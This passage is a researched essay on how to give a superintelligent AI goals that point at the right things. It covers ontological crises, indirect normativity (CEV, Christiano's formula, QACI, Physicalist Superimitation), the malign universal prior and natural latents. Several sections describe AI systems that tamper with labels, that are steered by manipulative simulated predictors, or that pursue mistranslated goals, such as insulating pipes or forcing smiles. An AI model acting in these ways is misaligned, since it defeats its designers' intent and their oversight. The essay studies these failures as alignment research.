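| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The sensor readings determine where φ maps the two end cells. In the fifth cell, the new model predicts the "right end" reading with certainty. If φ gave the old right end a probability of only *w*, this would add −log *w* to the total, a term that is smallest when *w* is 1. The three middle cells all give the same reading, so only the transitions distinguish them. The third cell is equally far from both ends and has no counterpart among the old four, so φ splits it about equally between the old model's two middle cells.

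The translation still loses information. If the agent moves right from the third cell, the new model predicts that it will arrive in the fourth. Translating this prediction into the old model and back gives the fourth cell a probability of only 36 per cent and the right end a probability of about 50 per cent. This does no harm here because the goal is an end cell. If the goal had been the third of the old four cells, the new third cell would have a utility of about 0.5 and the new fourth cell a utility of 1.

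Most people would expect the agent to stand at the right end. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it thought. In the old corridor, "at the right end" and "three steps from the left end" describe the same cell, and U₀ doesn't record which description the designers meant. The method picks the end because the sensor reading there is distinctive. If the designers had cared about the distance from the left, the agent would stand in the wrong cell, and the total that the method minimises wouldn't show the mistake.

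The method also can't give different values to things that the old model didn't distinguish. Suppose the new model distinguishes the real right end from a painted screen that looks the same and blocks the agent in the same way. The sensor terms push φ to map both to the old right end, so both get a utility of 1. Two isotopes that behaved alike in the old model would also get the same value, even if the designers would have valued them differently.

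De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for this class of models and would take too much computation for large models. Even for the corridor, the search got stuck at several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or new sensors and motors. He would also like to know how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

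De Blanc imagines that, in practice, programmers would define a family of possible models and translate the utility function into all of them before turning the agent on. They would have to anticipate the agent's discoveries well enough to include the right model. They would also need to understand the first model, and he points out that people may not be able to understand a model that an agent has learned from experience.

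### How far later theory has come

In 2015 Nate Soares wrote a paper on two problems for an agent that is part of a larger world. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), the agent has to infer from its senses what kind of universe contains it and learn to achieve complex goals there. Soares discusses attempts to state these problems formally, which would not in itself solve them.

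Work on universal agents has mostly kept using rewards, as Genewein and colleagues do in their 2026 account of AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces an agent called AIQI whose hypotheses predict its future total reward without modelling the environment. Finding anything that corresponds to diamonds in such an agent's hypotheses would be even harder, because they don't have to describe a world at all.

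The most relevant advance is the general version of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter published in December 2025. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function over histories of actions and observations. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*. The agent should press the button at some point, but pressing it one step later is always better. Mennen used almost the same example in 2012 and imposed a similar condition.

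Much of the paper is about hypotheses that stop making predictions after a finite time. One interpretation is that the agent has died. Another is that the hypothesis leaves what comes next unspecified, and the agent should assume the worst outcome that is still possible. The choice between them can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always pays 1, while a risky action pays 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before it pays. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. If ending means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 and always taking the safe one is worth 1, so the agent should play safe. If ending means ignorance, the worst possible reward at each later step is 1, which raises the value of always taking the risky action to 4/3, so the agent should take the risk.

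Designers of a goal therefore have to decide how to value futures that a hypothesis leaves blank. Wyeth and Hutter show what follows from each choice but don't address how to find diamond in the agent's model. The result in *Save the Princess* implies that some function over histories would express the goal, but to write that function the designers would still need a way to count diamonds in every world the agent considers. If they had the function and it was continuous, the theorem would guarantee that it has an optimal policy.

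### Could a machine find the category automatically?

People might not have to write the rule if a machine could find the right part of the model from examples. In the vault problem, the machine would look for a reporter that uses a predictor's calculations to output whether the diamond is still there. *Implications of automated ontology identification* considers a method that always finds a reporter that never outputs yes when the true answer is no, and that outputs yes in at least one case that people couldn't label.

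Such a method could build on its own results. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases in which the diamond is safe, and people can recognise 100 of them. The first reporter correctly identifies at least one more. The designers add it to the labelled cases, train another predictor and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor whose calculations contain the information they need, they will identify all 1,000 cases within 900 rounds. With infinitely many cases, the process might never finish, and the write-up acknowledges that it contains no proof of convergence.

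According to the write-up, this result is too good to be true, because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases often depends on what people value. In one example from the discussion, a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. All the dog's organs look healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth, so it starves. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. Somebody who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules couldn't have put this difference into the labels. To handle both cases, the method would have to extend "healthy" and "diamond" correctly or stop extending them at the right point, and either would require information about human values that nobody gave it.

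This argument is informal and doesn't prove that automated ontology identification is impossible. Commenters on *Implications of automated ontology identification* found several weak points. One noticed that the argument starts with questions that have clear answers and ends with questions whose meaning is in doubt. The assumption that a suitable predictor always exists is much less plausible for the second group, so its strange conclusions are unsurprising. Another suggested that the reporter could answer "ambiguous", since a planner trying to protect a diamond needs only one plan that clearly succeeds and can avoid the doubtful ones. A third observed that people reliably learn each other's concepts from very few examples, though this may be because they have similar inductive biases.

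The suggestion about ambiguous answers seems the most useful, but it suits a guard better than a maximiser, because a guard can stay close to familiar situations. An agent that wants as much diamond as possible has a reason to look for unfamiliar ones, and a reporter would have to recognise every case in which the concept was no longer clear.

The iteration argument is also more fragile than the write-up suggests. The proposal is that the method could still build on itself with a considerably weaker safety guarantee, but errors accumulate over the rounds. If each round had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of getting through 900 rounds without one would be about 41 per cent. So a very reliable but imperfect method could extend a concept a little way but not indefinitely.

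Even a proof of impossibility would cover only automatic methods that work from a narrow set of labels. People could still study a model piece by piece, find where it represents diamond, and decide whether carbon-14 counts when they reached that question.

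## Can a formula point to people instead of describing the goal?

With indirect specification, designers don't have to decide in advance whether carbon-14 counts as diamond, because the utility function refers to whatever certain people would decide. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. According to EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, such a specification typically refers to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

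### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky gave the best-known informal version in 2004, when he proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that extrapolates Fred's volition gives him box B instead of the empty box he requested, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

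"Coherent" refers to combining many people's wishes. The machine should act where their extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be cautious when the extrapolation could have many different results, or one that would make no sense to the person today.

This describes an aim, not a formula. To program it, someone would have to define what counts as a person, and decide which facts to tell Fred, in what order, and how much agreement is enough.

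### A record, a model and a setting

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the idea precise. He didn't consider the result an adequate solution. But as far as he knew, it was the first exact specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions. With the details that *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, adds, it has four steps:

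1. Collect high-resolution data about a real person, such as brain scans and a record of how the person responds to known inputs. Call this record *d*.
2. Condition a universal prior on *d* to pick out the simplest program that reproduces it. Call this program *M* and treat it as a model of the person.
3. Define a simulated setting *E* in which *M* can deliberate for a very long time, with enormous computing power and the ability to make copies of itself.
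4. Take whatever utility function *M* finally reports as the agent's utility function.

The agent doesn't have to run this deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post that criticises the proposal, compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is short and exact, although calculating *n* is very hard. An agent could similarly use what it knows about people to estimate what *M* would report, and act on its best estimate. It could be confident that *M* would not ask for a planet full of 20-nanometre paperclips long before it knew anything else about the answer. One risk is that the agent might decide that running the whole deliberation is the best way to find the answer, and use a great deal of matter to do so.

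The formula also removes the incentive to tamper with labels. Tricking the living person achieves nothing, because the utility function depends on a mathematical object that is fixed once the designers choose *d* and *E*. The agent could still influence the result if the deliberators simulated it and listened to it, so they would have to be careful about what they ran.

### Two files as bookmarks

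Tamsin Leake's 2022 proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), doesn't need a brain scan. A person sits at a computer that holds a large file of unique data, called the question. Perhaps a day later, the person saves a second file, called the answer. The two files mark the start and end of a stretch of real history.

The formula covers programs that might be our universe, giving simpler ones more weight. In each program, it finds the question file, replaces the question with a different one, runs the universe forward and reads the file that the person saves in response. In that file, the person can request another interval with a new question, so later days can build on earlier ones, and the last answer defines the goal.

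The person in each interval has an ordinary body and an ordinary office, so nobody has to design an artificial setting. The interval also ends before anybody starts the AI, so the AI can't interfere with it. A file is easier to define than diamond or happiness because it is an exact string of bits.

The formula still has to find that string in a universe. A million random bits will almost never occur twice by chance, but the computer may hold copies in memory and on disk. If the formula changes only the copy on disk, the person may go on reading the old question. A rule for reading bits out of matter could also contain the whole file, in which case it would output the file from any rock. Leake addresses this by giving simpler rules more weight. A rule that spells out a million random bits starts with about 2^−1,000,000 of the weight of one that doesn't.

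### Finding the user in physics

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, raises a difficulty for anyone who starts from a record of a person. It isn't clear whether a person's outputs are muscle movements, signals at the surface of the brain, or perhaps an inner monologue. If designers attach sensors to the muscles, the AI may end up with a pointer to the sensors. Her own proposal, Physicalist Superimitation (formerly PreDCA), looks for the person in the AI's hypotheses about the universe. "Superimitation" means pursuing another agent's goals better than that agent can. For each hypothesis, the AI should:

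1. identify all the agents in that universe
2. pick out the one that is the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one
3. infer the user's utility function

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, scoring each hypothesis by the utility function of the user it contains.

The first step uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which a hypothesis states which computations the universe is running, not what one agent will see. To decide which computations are agents, Kosoy proposes a measure of agency. Let K be the length of the shortest program for something, as before. If we hold the agent's prior fixed, a policy π has the score

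g(π) = max over U of [K(simplest policy that does at least as well as π at maximising U) − K(U)]

Suppose some goal takes 200 bits to state, and every policy that achieves it as well as π does takes at least 5,000 bits to specify. Then π scores at least 4,800. The measure is meant to reject contrived goals that fit the behaviour perfectly, such as the goal of behaving exactly as π does. That interpretation scores about zero because stating the goal also takes about 5,000 bits.

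Kosoy uses causation to pick out the user. The AI starts running in a room with one person, whom it watches through a camera and who can see everything it prints on a terminal. The two affect each other more quickly and directly than the AI affects any other agent. The AI imitates the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it has no reason to modify them. Kosoy warns that the room must contain no other agents, and compares the danger to *The Fly*, a film in which an experiment merges a scientist with an insect.

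The measure of agency already needs revision. One reader pointed out that a very effective agent may score low if it is a short program that searches through every option. Kosoy agreed, and expects a realistic version to count computing time as well as program length. She had also conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function almost uniquely. This is false, because two utility functions can differ only in what follows an action the agent never takes. She accepted the counterexample and suggested several ways to weaken the conjecture.

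Another problem is that infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't let an agent place negative value on the running of a computation, a constraint Kosoy calls bizarre. A user who wants there to be less suffering might place negative value on some computations. Kosoy thinks the difference may not matter much in practice, because the AI would have no strong incentive to run such computations, but she has no proof.

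### What remains to be written by hand

None of these proposals requires a list of human values, but each leaves designers with other things to write:

| Proposal | What designers must write down |
|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Who counts as a person; what "knew more" and "thought faster" mean; how to combine people's wishes |
| Christiano's formula | The record; the language of the universal prior; the simulated setting; when deliberation ends; how to read the result as a utility function |
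| Question-answer counterfactual interval | The two files; a prior over universes; rules for finding a file and choosing between copies; the first question |
| Physicalist Superimitation | A prior over universes; the measure of agency and its threshold; the causal test for the user; the rule for inferring the user's utility function |

The third proposal is the most concrete about the person, and the fourth is the most ambitious about physics. Kosoy calls her scheme informal and says most of the mathematics it needs doesn't exist yet.

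### Programs that reproduce the record

The second step of Christiano's formula assumes the simplest program that reproduces the record is a model of the person. A detailed record rules out nearly all crude models, since a slightly wrong copy of a brain soon makes wrong predictions. But it can't rule out a program that contains something else that predicts the person correctly.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) lists four programs that could all predict what somebody will type next. The first simulates the person and the room, the second the Earth, and the third the universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs. The whole universe may therefore take fewer bits to specify than one room, because its initial state is simpler, although the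 program then needs extra instructions to find the person.

The fourth program may be shorter still. Xu's analogy is a programming language in which you have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language is to put an ordinary program inside quotation marks and add a command to run it. An indirect route through a simpler universe might save bits in the same way.

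The danger is that a short program could simulate a universe whose inhabitants manipulate the program's output. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Xu estimates that these rules take about 6 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life 8 bytes, and an instruction to read a certain cell at certain times 2 bytes. Allowing for error, a universe with intelligent beings might take 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. If these beings work out that somebody elsewhere is using a universal prior to make decisions, they could control the cells that the program reads. They would output correct predictions until an important decision came up, and then output whatever served their own aims.

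The beings would have an advantage because they could ignore most universes. Xu guesses that they would care about only between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and about one in a thousand decisions. Concentrating their predictions there would multiply their weight by between 10^9 and 10^12, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

This would be especially bad for Christiano's formula. Suppose the program with the manipulators is 20 bits shorter than the faithful model and both reproduce the record. The shorter program then gets about a million times more weight, and a longer record won't change that as long as the manipulators keep matching it. The record doesn't cover the deliberation itself, so the manipulators could report any utility function they liked. Christiano knew of this type of problem and had published *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) four months before the formula.

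Critics have raised several objections:

- A program that predicts correctly and later switches to manipulation should be longer than one that never switches. Xu replies that the switch costs no extra bits, because the beings decide on it themselves and it isn't written into the program.
- Different civilisations would pull in different directions and cancel out. But weight falls exponentially with length, so the simplest civilisation that cares about a decision could outweigh the rest.
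- The beings can't observe which part of their universe the program reads. They would have to guess, though they could try many places at once, and a faithful program also needs bits to locate one particular person.
- The universal prior is uncomputable. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside a program therefore can't run it, or simulate anyone who does, which makes it unclear how they could search for universes where people use it.

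The last objection seems the strongest, but it doesn't settle the matter. The beings might learn enough about a calculation to influence it without being able to carry it out. A machine could also use only an approximation of the universal prior, which beings with more computing power might be able to simulate. But an approximation that penalised long running times would count heavily against a program that had to run a whole civilisation first. Nobody has calculated the lengths of the competing programs, so we don't know whether the manipulators would win. The argument shows only that a perfect match with the record doesn't rule them out.

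The same question applies to Leake's formula, since some of the universes it considers may contain simulated copies of the two files. Kosoy designed her physicalist framework partly in response. An agent like AIXI tries to explain its own observations. If Alice and Bob reason this way and Alice is much more influential, outsiders have more reason to simulate what she sees, so she will give more weight than Bob to the hypothesis that she is in a simulation. In Kosoy's framework, if Alice observes Bob closely, a convincing simulation of her would have to include him. Bob would then consider himself part of that simulation, so the two should agree about how likely it is. By the same reasoning, the AI should not adopt a simulation hypothesis that its user would reject.

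This agreement is a conjecture. It could fail if a crude imitation of the user were enough to fool the AI, since the user might not accept the imitation as themselves. It also requires the user to reason as a physicalist agent, and Kosoy is unsure whether people do. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she mentions another option, an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. To build one, researchers might have to study which simple laws produce intelligent life and what that life would want, which she thinks could be very difficult.

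### Is the idealised person still the one intended?

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that even if the formula picks out the right person, designers still have to choose whose brain to use, at what age, in what environment and for how long. Each choice may change the answer, even though these look like technical settings. For example, hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But being able to suffer from hunger may be part of what makes people care about others who are hungry.

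Centuries of deliberation could also go wrong in foreseeable ways. A group of copies with nobody else to talk to might persuade one another of something the original person would have found horrifying. The copies would know about this danger and could check each other's reasoning or start again from an earlier copy, which is an advantage over a fixed list of values. But these safeguards work only if the copies recognise the mistake, and they might not see a shared change of values as one.

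The order of the deliberation could matter too. Suppose someone decides that a chimpanzee is a person after reading two arguments in one order, but would decide that it isn't after reading them in the other. Then there is no single intended category for the formula to identify. Christiano's formula still returns an answer, but the answer depends on the setting. Yudkowsky's caution about wishes that could turn out in different ways is more sensible here, though somebody would have to define how much variation is too much.

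Some people doubt that humans have utility functions at all. Kosoy replies that astrophysicists can use the idea of the Sun's centre of mass even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun. The comparison is fair for ordinary decisions, where a little vagueness does no harm. It is less reassuring for a maximiser, which may look for outcomes exactly where the person's values are vague.

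Pointing to people makes the designers' task smaller. They can leave questions about carbon-14 and the chimpanzee to the deliberators, and concentrate on a record, a pair of files or a room with one person in it. It is much easier to check that a room holds only one person than to check that a definition of happiness is complete. But the formula has to identify that person correctly in hypotheses that its designers will never read. If it picks out a sensor or a simulator instead, the real person's objections won't count as evidence about the goal.

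## Would a superintelligence share our categories anyway?

A formula that refers to people, like a utility function about diamonds, has to identify something in a model that its designers didn't write. This would be much easier if a superintelligence used human categories anyway because they are good for predicting the world. Designers could then search its model for a variable that meant "happiness" instead of defining happiness themselves. But a better model may divide up the world differently, so some human categories may not match anything in it.

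### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem*, by the researcher John Wentworth, treats a person as a Bayesian agent whose utility depends mostly on latent variables. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from light and sound. They also care about how things really are, even when they will never find out. For example, you may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life since.

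Suppose somebody wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with a false belief that they are. An AI that tries to help could use the person's own model of the world, but that model makes bad predictions. A better model has no ghosts in it, so if the AI uses one, the person's utility function loses one of its inputs. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Solving it requires working out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

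De Blanc describes a similar problem, called an ontological crisis, that arises when an agent revises its own model. Here the mismatch exists from the start, and improving the AI's model can't remove it because the faulty model is the person's.

Wentworth is more optimistic about trees. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs in many places on Earth, and an observer who examines one tree learns something about the others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern and use it to make predictions.

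### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea from trees to most of the things people talk about. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* gives it in two parts:

- The physical world "abstracts well". For most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system, and these small summaries are the concepts people typically use.
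- Many different kinds of mind will learn to use approximately the same summaries.

A gas is the standard example. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and volume, are enough for nearly all practical predictions. Nate Soares imagines trying to predict the velocity of one molecule after a long time. With near-perfect knowledge of the starting positions and enough computing power, you could simulate every collision. Without them, you can only give the range of velocities that fits the average energy of the gas. A superintelligence that can't run the exact simulation has to use the same summary as a human physicist, because no summary short of the full simulation gives a better prediction.

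The example can't show that "tree" and "happiness" are like this, because a gas in a sealed container is a very well-behaved system. If they were like this, a superintelligence would need them too.

### A theorem about two agents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which one agent's latent variable will reappear in another agent's model. Two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as the left and right halves of a container of gas. They assign the same probability to every combination of observations, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that, whichever latent variable Bob uses, hers is a function of it, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers.

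The theorem uses two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- Mediation. Once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy. You can recover Λ from either part alone: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature nearly meets them. Both halves of the container have the same temperature, so you can measure it in either one. Once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules on the right from the detailed motion of those on the left, because chaotic collisions have erased any other connection.

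Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent variable fully accounts for the relationship between X₁ and X₂, a condition called mediation. They prove that, under this assumption, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable is natural.

A natural latent is enough to ensure that Bob's latent variable determines Alice's temperature. Suppose it didn't. Then for some value of Bob's variable, the temperature could still be either 20 or 30 degrees, say with equal probability. By mediation, the two halves of the container are independent once we know Bob's variable, so half the time one side would indicate 20 degrees and the other 30. But by redundancy, the two sides always indicate the same temperature, and Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, so this is a contradiction.

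The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob may choose any latent variable that satisfies mediation. He could choose the complete state of the left half, since once you know everything about the left half, learning the right half gives you no more information about it. Alice's variable therefore has to be a function of the left half alone. Bob could equally well choose the right half, so her variable also has to be a function of the right half alone. The redundancy condition consists of these two requirements.

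If Bob's latent variable is also natural, each is a function of the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different names. Otherwise, Bob's variable may contain a lot of extra detail, but Alice's is still a function of it. This is hopeful for designers because if "diamond" were a natural latent in their own model, a superintelligence that met the theorem's conditions would have to represent the same information, however strange the rest of its model was.

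### A coin and a box of stationery

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They express the errors in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome.

In their worked example, Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority side is nearly redundant, since the two batches almost always have the same one unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first. The uncertainty is this small because a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the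 majority side is in doubt only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53, which is 6 per cent of the range.

The theorem limits the final error to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Anything that mediates between the two batches must therefore determine the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

The same calculation applies to the two agents who drew stationery through a hatch and made identical predictions. Agent A, like Carol, considered every fixed share equally likely, while agent B believed the items came from a pile that gained a duplicate of every item drawn. After 1,000 draws, B's pile also mediates between those draws and the next 1,000, since the later draws depend only on what the pile now contains. So A's share and B's pile must both nearly determine which item is in the majority. The pile determines it exactly, because it contains an extra paperclip for every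 paperclip drawn.

The agents therefore share at least one concept, even though they disagree completely about what is in the box. But they don't share every concept. Later draws reveal only roughly what the pile contains, so the exact contents aren't redundant, and A's model has no variable for a growing pile. An instruction to leave the contents of the box alone would still mean different things to the two agents.

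### What the theorem assumes

Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are single draws from A's box instead of batches of 1,000. The two draws are both paperclips, both staples, or mixed, each with probability 1/3. Since any combination can occur, you can recover only a constant with certainty from either draw alone. But a constant can't explain why the two draws match two-thirds of the time. So there is no natural latent, although A's explanation of the draws is sensible. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts, and the parts are independent once you know that value.

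The agents also have to divide the world the same way. In a photograph of a red bicycle, you can recover the bicycle's colour from almost any small patch of its frame, so colour is redundant across patches. If another agent divides the same photograph into a map of brightness and a map of hue, the brightness map alone won't reveal the colour. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some division.

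The assumption that the agents make the same predictions is harder to justify, because a superintelligence should predict better than its designers. The theorem only requires the agents to agree in their predictions about the two parts in question, and people predict many everyday things about as well as anyone could. But designers have no reason to expect such agreement about the new situations a powerful agent might create.

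Even when every condition holds, the result may not be what the person wanted. Suppose the believer in ghosts hears noises in both the attic and the cellar on some nights and in neither on others. The believer explains this with a latent variable for whether the ghosts are restless, while the AI uses one for whether the pipes are cold. Both variables are natural, so each is a function of the other, and the ghosts are "restless" on exactly the nights when the pipes are cold. This translation works perfectly for predicting noises, but an AI that used it to pursue the believer's goal of happy ghosts would insulate the pipes.

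A related difficulty is that an agent that changes the world enough can destroy the conditions that made a category natural. Hibbard's smiles are an example. In ordinary life, a person's mood largely explains why their face and tone of voice go together, and you can often read it from either. Mood is therefore roughly a natural latent, and a machine that studied people would probably represent it. But if the machine wired people's faces into permanent smiles, the face would no longer reveal the mood, so mood would lose the redundancy that made it a natural latent.

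### How similar are the representations of different networks?

The theorem doesn't establish how common natural latents are, so we partly need experiments to find out. Wentworth and Lorell find the evidence encouraging. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations, which are the lists of numbers a network converts each picture or sentence into.

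In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues turned this observation into the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes Huh and colleagues' main test, which used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, the researchers found the ten pictures that an image model represented most similarly to the pair's picture, and the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to its caption. They then counted how many of the same pairs appeared on both lists.

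Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with a much larger collection, and the overlap almost disappeared. The table combines their results with more recent ones from Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*

| Representations compared | Items to choose from | Average overlap out of ten | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (chance) | 1,024 | 0.1 | Koepke and colleagues |
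| Image and language model, Wikipedia captions | 1,024 | 1.35 | Koepke and colleagues |
| Image and language model, web captions | 15 million | 0.08 | Koepke and colleagues |
| Image and language model, detailed captions | 1,024 | just over 3 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two models of the same type | 1,024 | about 5 | Herbst and colleagues |

Koepke and colleagues explain the drop using a photograph of a car. A small collection may contain only a few other cars, so both models pick them. In a large one, the image model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. Pairs of image models kept agreeing as the collection grew, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the change. When the researchers set the length of the lists of matches to one per cent of the collection, agreement between images and text held steady too. They conclude that the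 models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

This matters for goals because the hard cases depend on details. Two models could pick out exactly the same pictures as showing stationery and still classify 20-nanometre paperclips differently.

### Does agreement grow with capability?

A superintelligence would be far more capable than any network in these experiments, so the trend may matter more than the current level. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the original trend was an artefact. Larger networks score higher on some similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so larger networks have more chances to score high by luck.

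To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, to measure how high the scores went by chance. They then checked how well the corrected scores correlated with the language models' capability. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. More capable models increasingly place the same things close to each other, but not at the same distances.

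*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adds that this agreement isn't limited to small neighbourhoods. The researchers linked all the items in each representation into a single network, keeping the total length of the links as short as possible. More capable models also agreed more about which items were linked. When the lengths of the links had to match as well, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

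Whether the trend continues in recent models seems to depend on the captions. Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off on the original Wikipedia data. Herbst and colleagues tested 21 language models and found a correlation of 0.46 between general knowledge and agreement with an image model on that data, but 0.66 on pictures with detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened those captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Skill at mathematics didn't correlate significantly with agreement. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) also reports that correcting for differences between captions of the same scene changes which models rank highest.

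So the trend looks real for broad relationships between things. But Herbst and colleagues used collections of 1,024 items, so their results don't answer the objection about detail, and Koepke and colleagues found that neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced close agreement on detail. These experiments also compare machines with each other, so they bear on human categories only indirectly, through the captions people wrote and the pictures they chose to take.

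### Human concepts inside networks

Researchers can also look inside a network for concepts that people recognise. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* describes dictionary learning, a method that has located concepts such as "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" inside a language model. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list.

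Researchers developed these tools because single neurons, the units that make up a network, seemed too hard to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) therefore said that a single neuron turns out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

More recently, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenged this view, finding that a language model's computations can be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

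This result gives some support to the idea of shared concepts. Neurons are part of the network itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features, which could account for some of the tidiness. People can't always understand a sparse description, but if many neurons have a meaning that people can name, the network has developed something like human concepts without being explicitly trained to.

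A name for a neuron is a category that someone has fitted to examples. Suppose a researcher looks at a hundred inputs that activate a neuron, sees that they all involve screwdrivers, and calls it the screwdriver neuron. The name predicts how the neuron will respond to an ordinary screwdriver, but is much weaker evidence about how it will respond to a screwdriver-shaped arrangement of molecules. A designer who wanted to use the neuron in a goal would need to know how it responds to both.

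### Do the useful summaries exist?

In 2023, Soares reviewed Wentworth's earlier mathematics and found it disappointing. One theorem was supposed to show how a few conserved quantities capture all the information that distant parts of a system contain about each other. Soares found that it worked only with infinitely many variables and had no useful finite version. He pointed out that the world contains only finitely many windows, so the theorem couldn't explain the concept of a window.

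The 2025 theorem answers this objection. It works with just two observables, and the coin example shows how to calculate the error in a finite case.

Wentworth had also used a theorem about when a small summary of the data can replace all of it. Soares objected that the theorem took the summary's existence for granted, when the interesting question was why such summaries exist so often and how to find them. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap. The objection still applies to *Natural Latents*, which proves what follows if a natural latent exists and describes when one does, but doesn't show that the world is full of them, or that "window" or "happiness" is one.

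Soares also guessed that if the definition were loose enough to include windows, it would include a huge number of other abstractions. Which ones a mind used would then depend on its design, its training and its goals. This is plausible, because a limited agent has to choose which distinctions to represent. Wentworth and Lorell expect some pressure toward shared abstractions, though they offer an intuition rather than a proof. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two things, so an agent with little memory has a reason to use it. It also contains everything you can learn from either thing alone, so an agent with unreliable sensors has a reason to use it too.

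### Human data and human scales

Networks could also agree simply because people made all their data. Photographers point cameras at things that interest people, and cameras record the light that human eyes can see. Writers describe the same things. A network trained on photographs and one trained on text would both learn about cars, because both kinds of data come from people who live among cars. A network that had seen only simulations of folding proteins might develop categories that no human has a word for.

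*Reality and Practice* (2026) makes a related point about the theory behind the Platonic hypothesis. It accepts that representations are converging, but argues that the mathematics only compares how each network relates its inputs to one another, and that the networks converge on a statistic about which things occur together in the data. The idea that they are discovering the true structure of reality goes beyond this.

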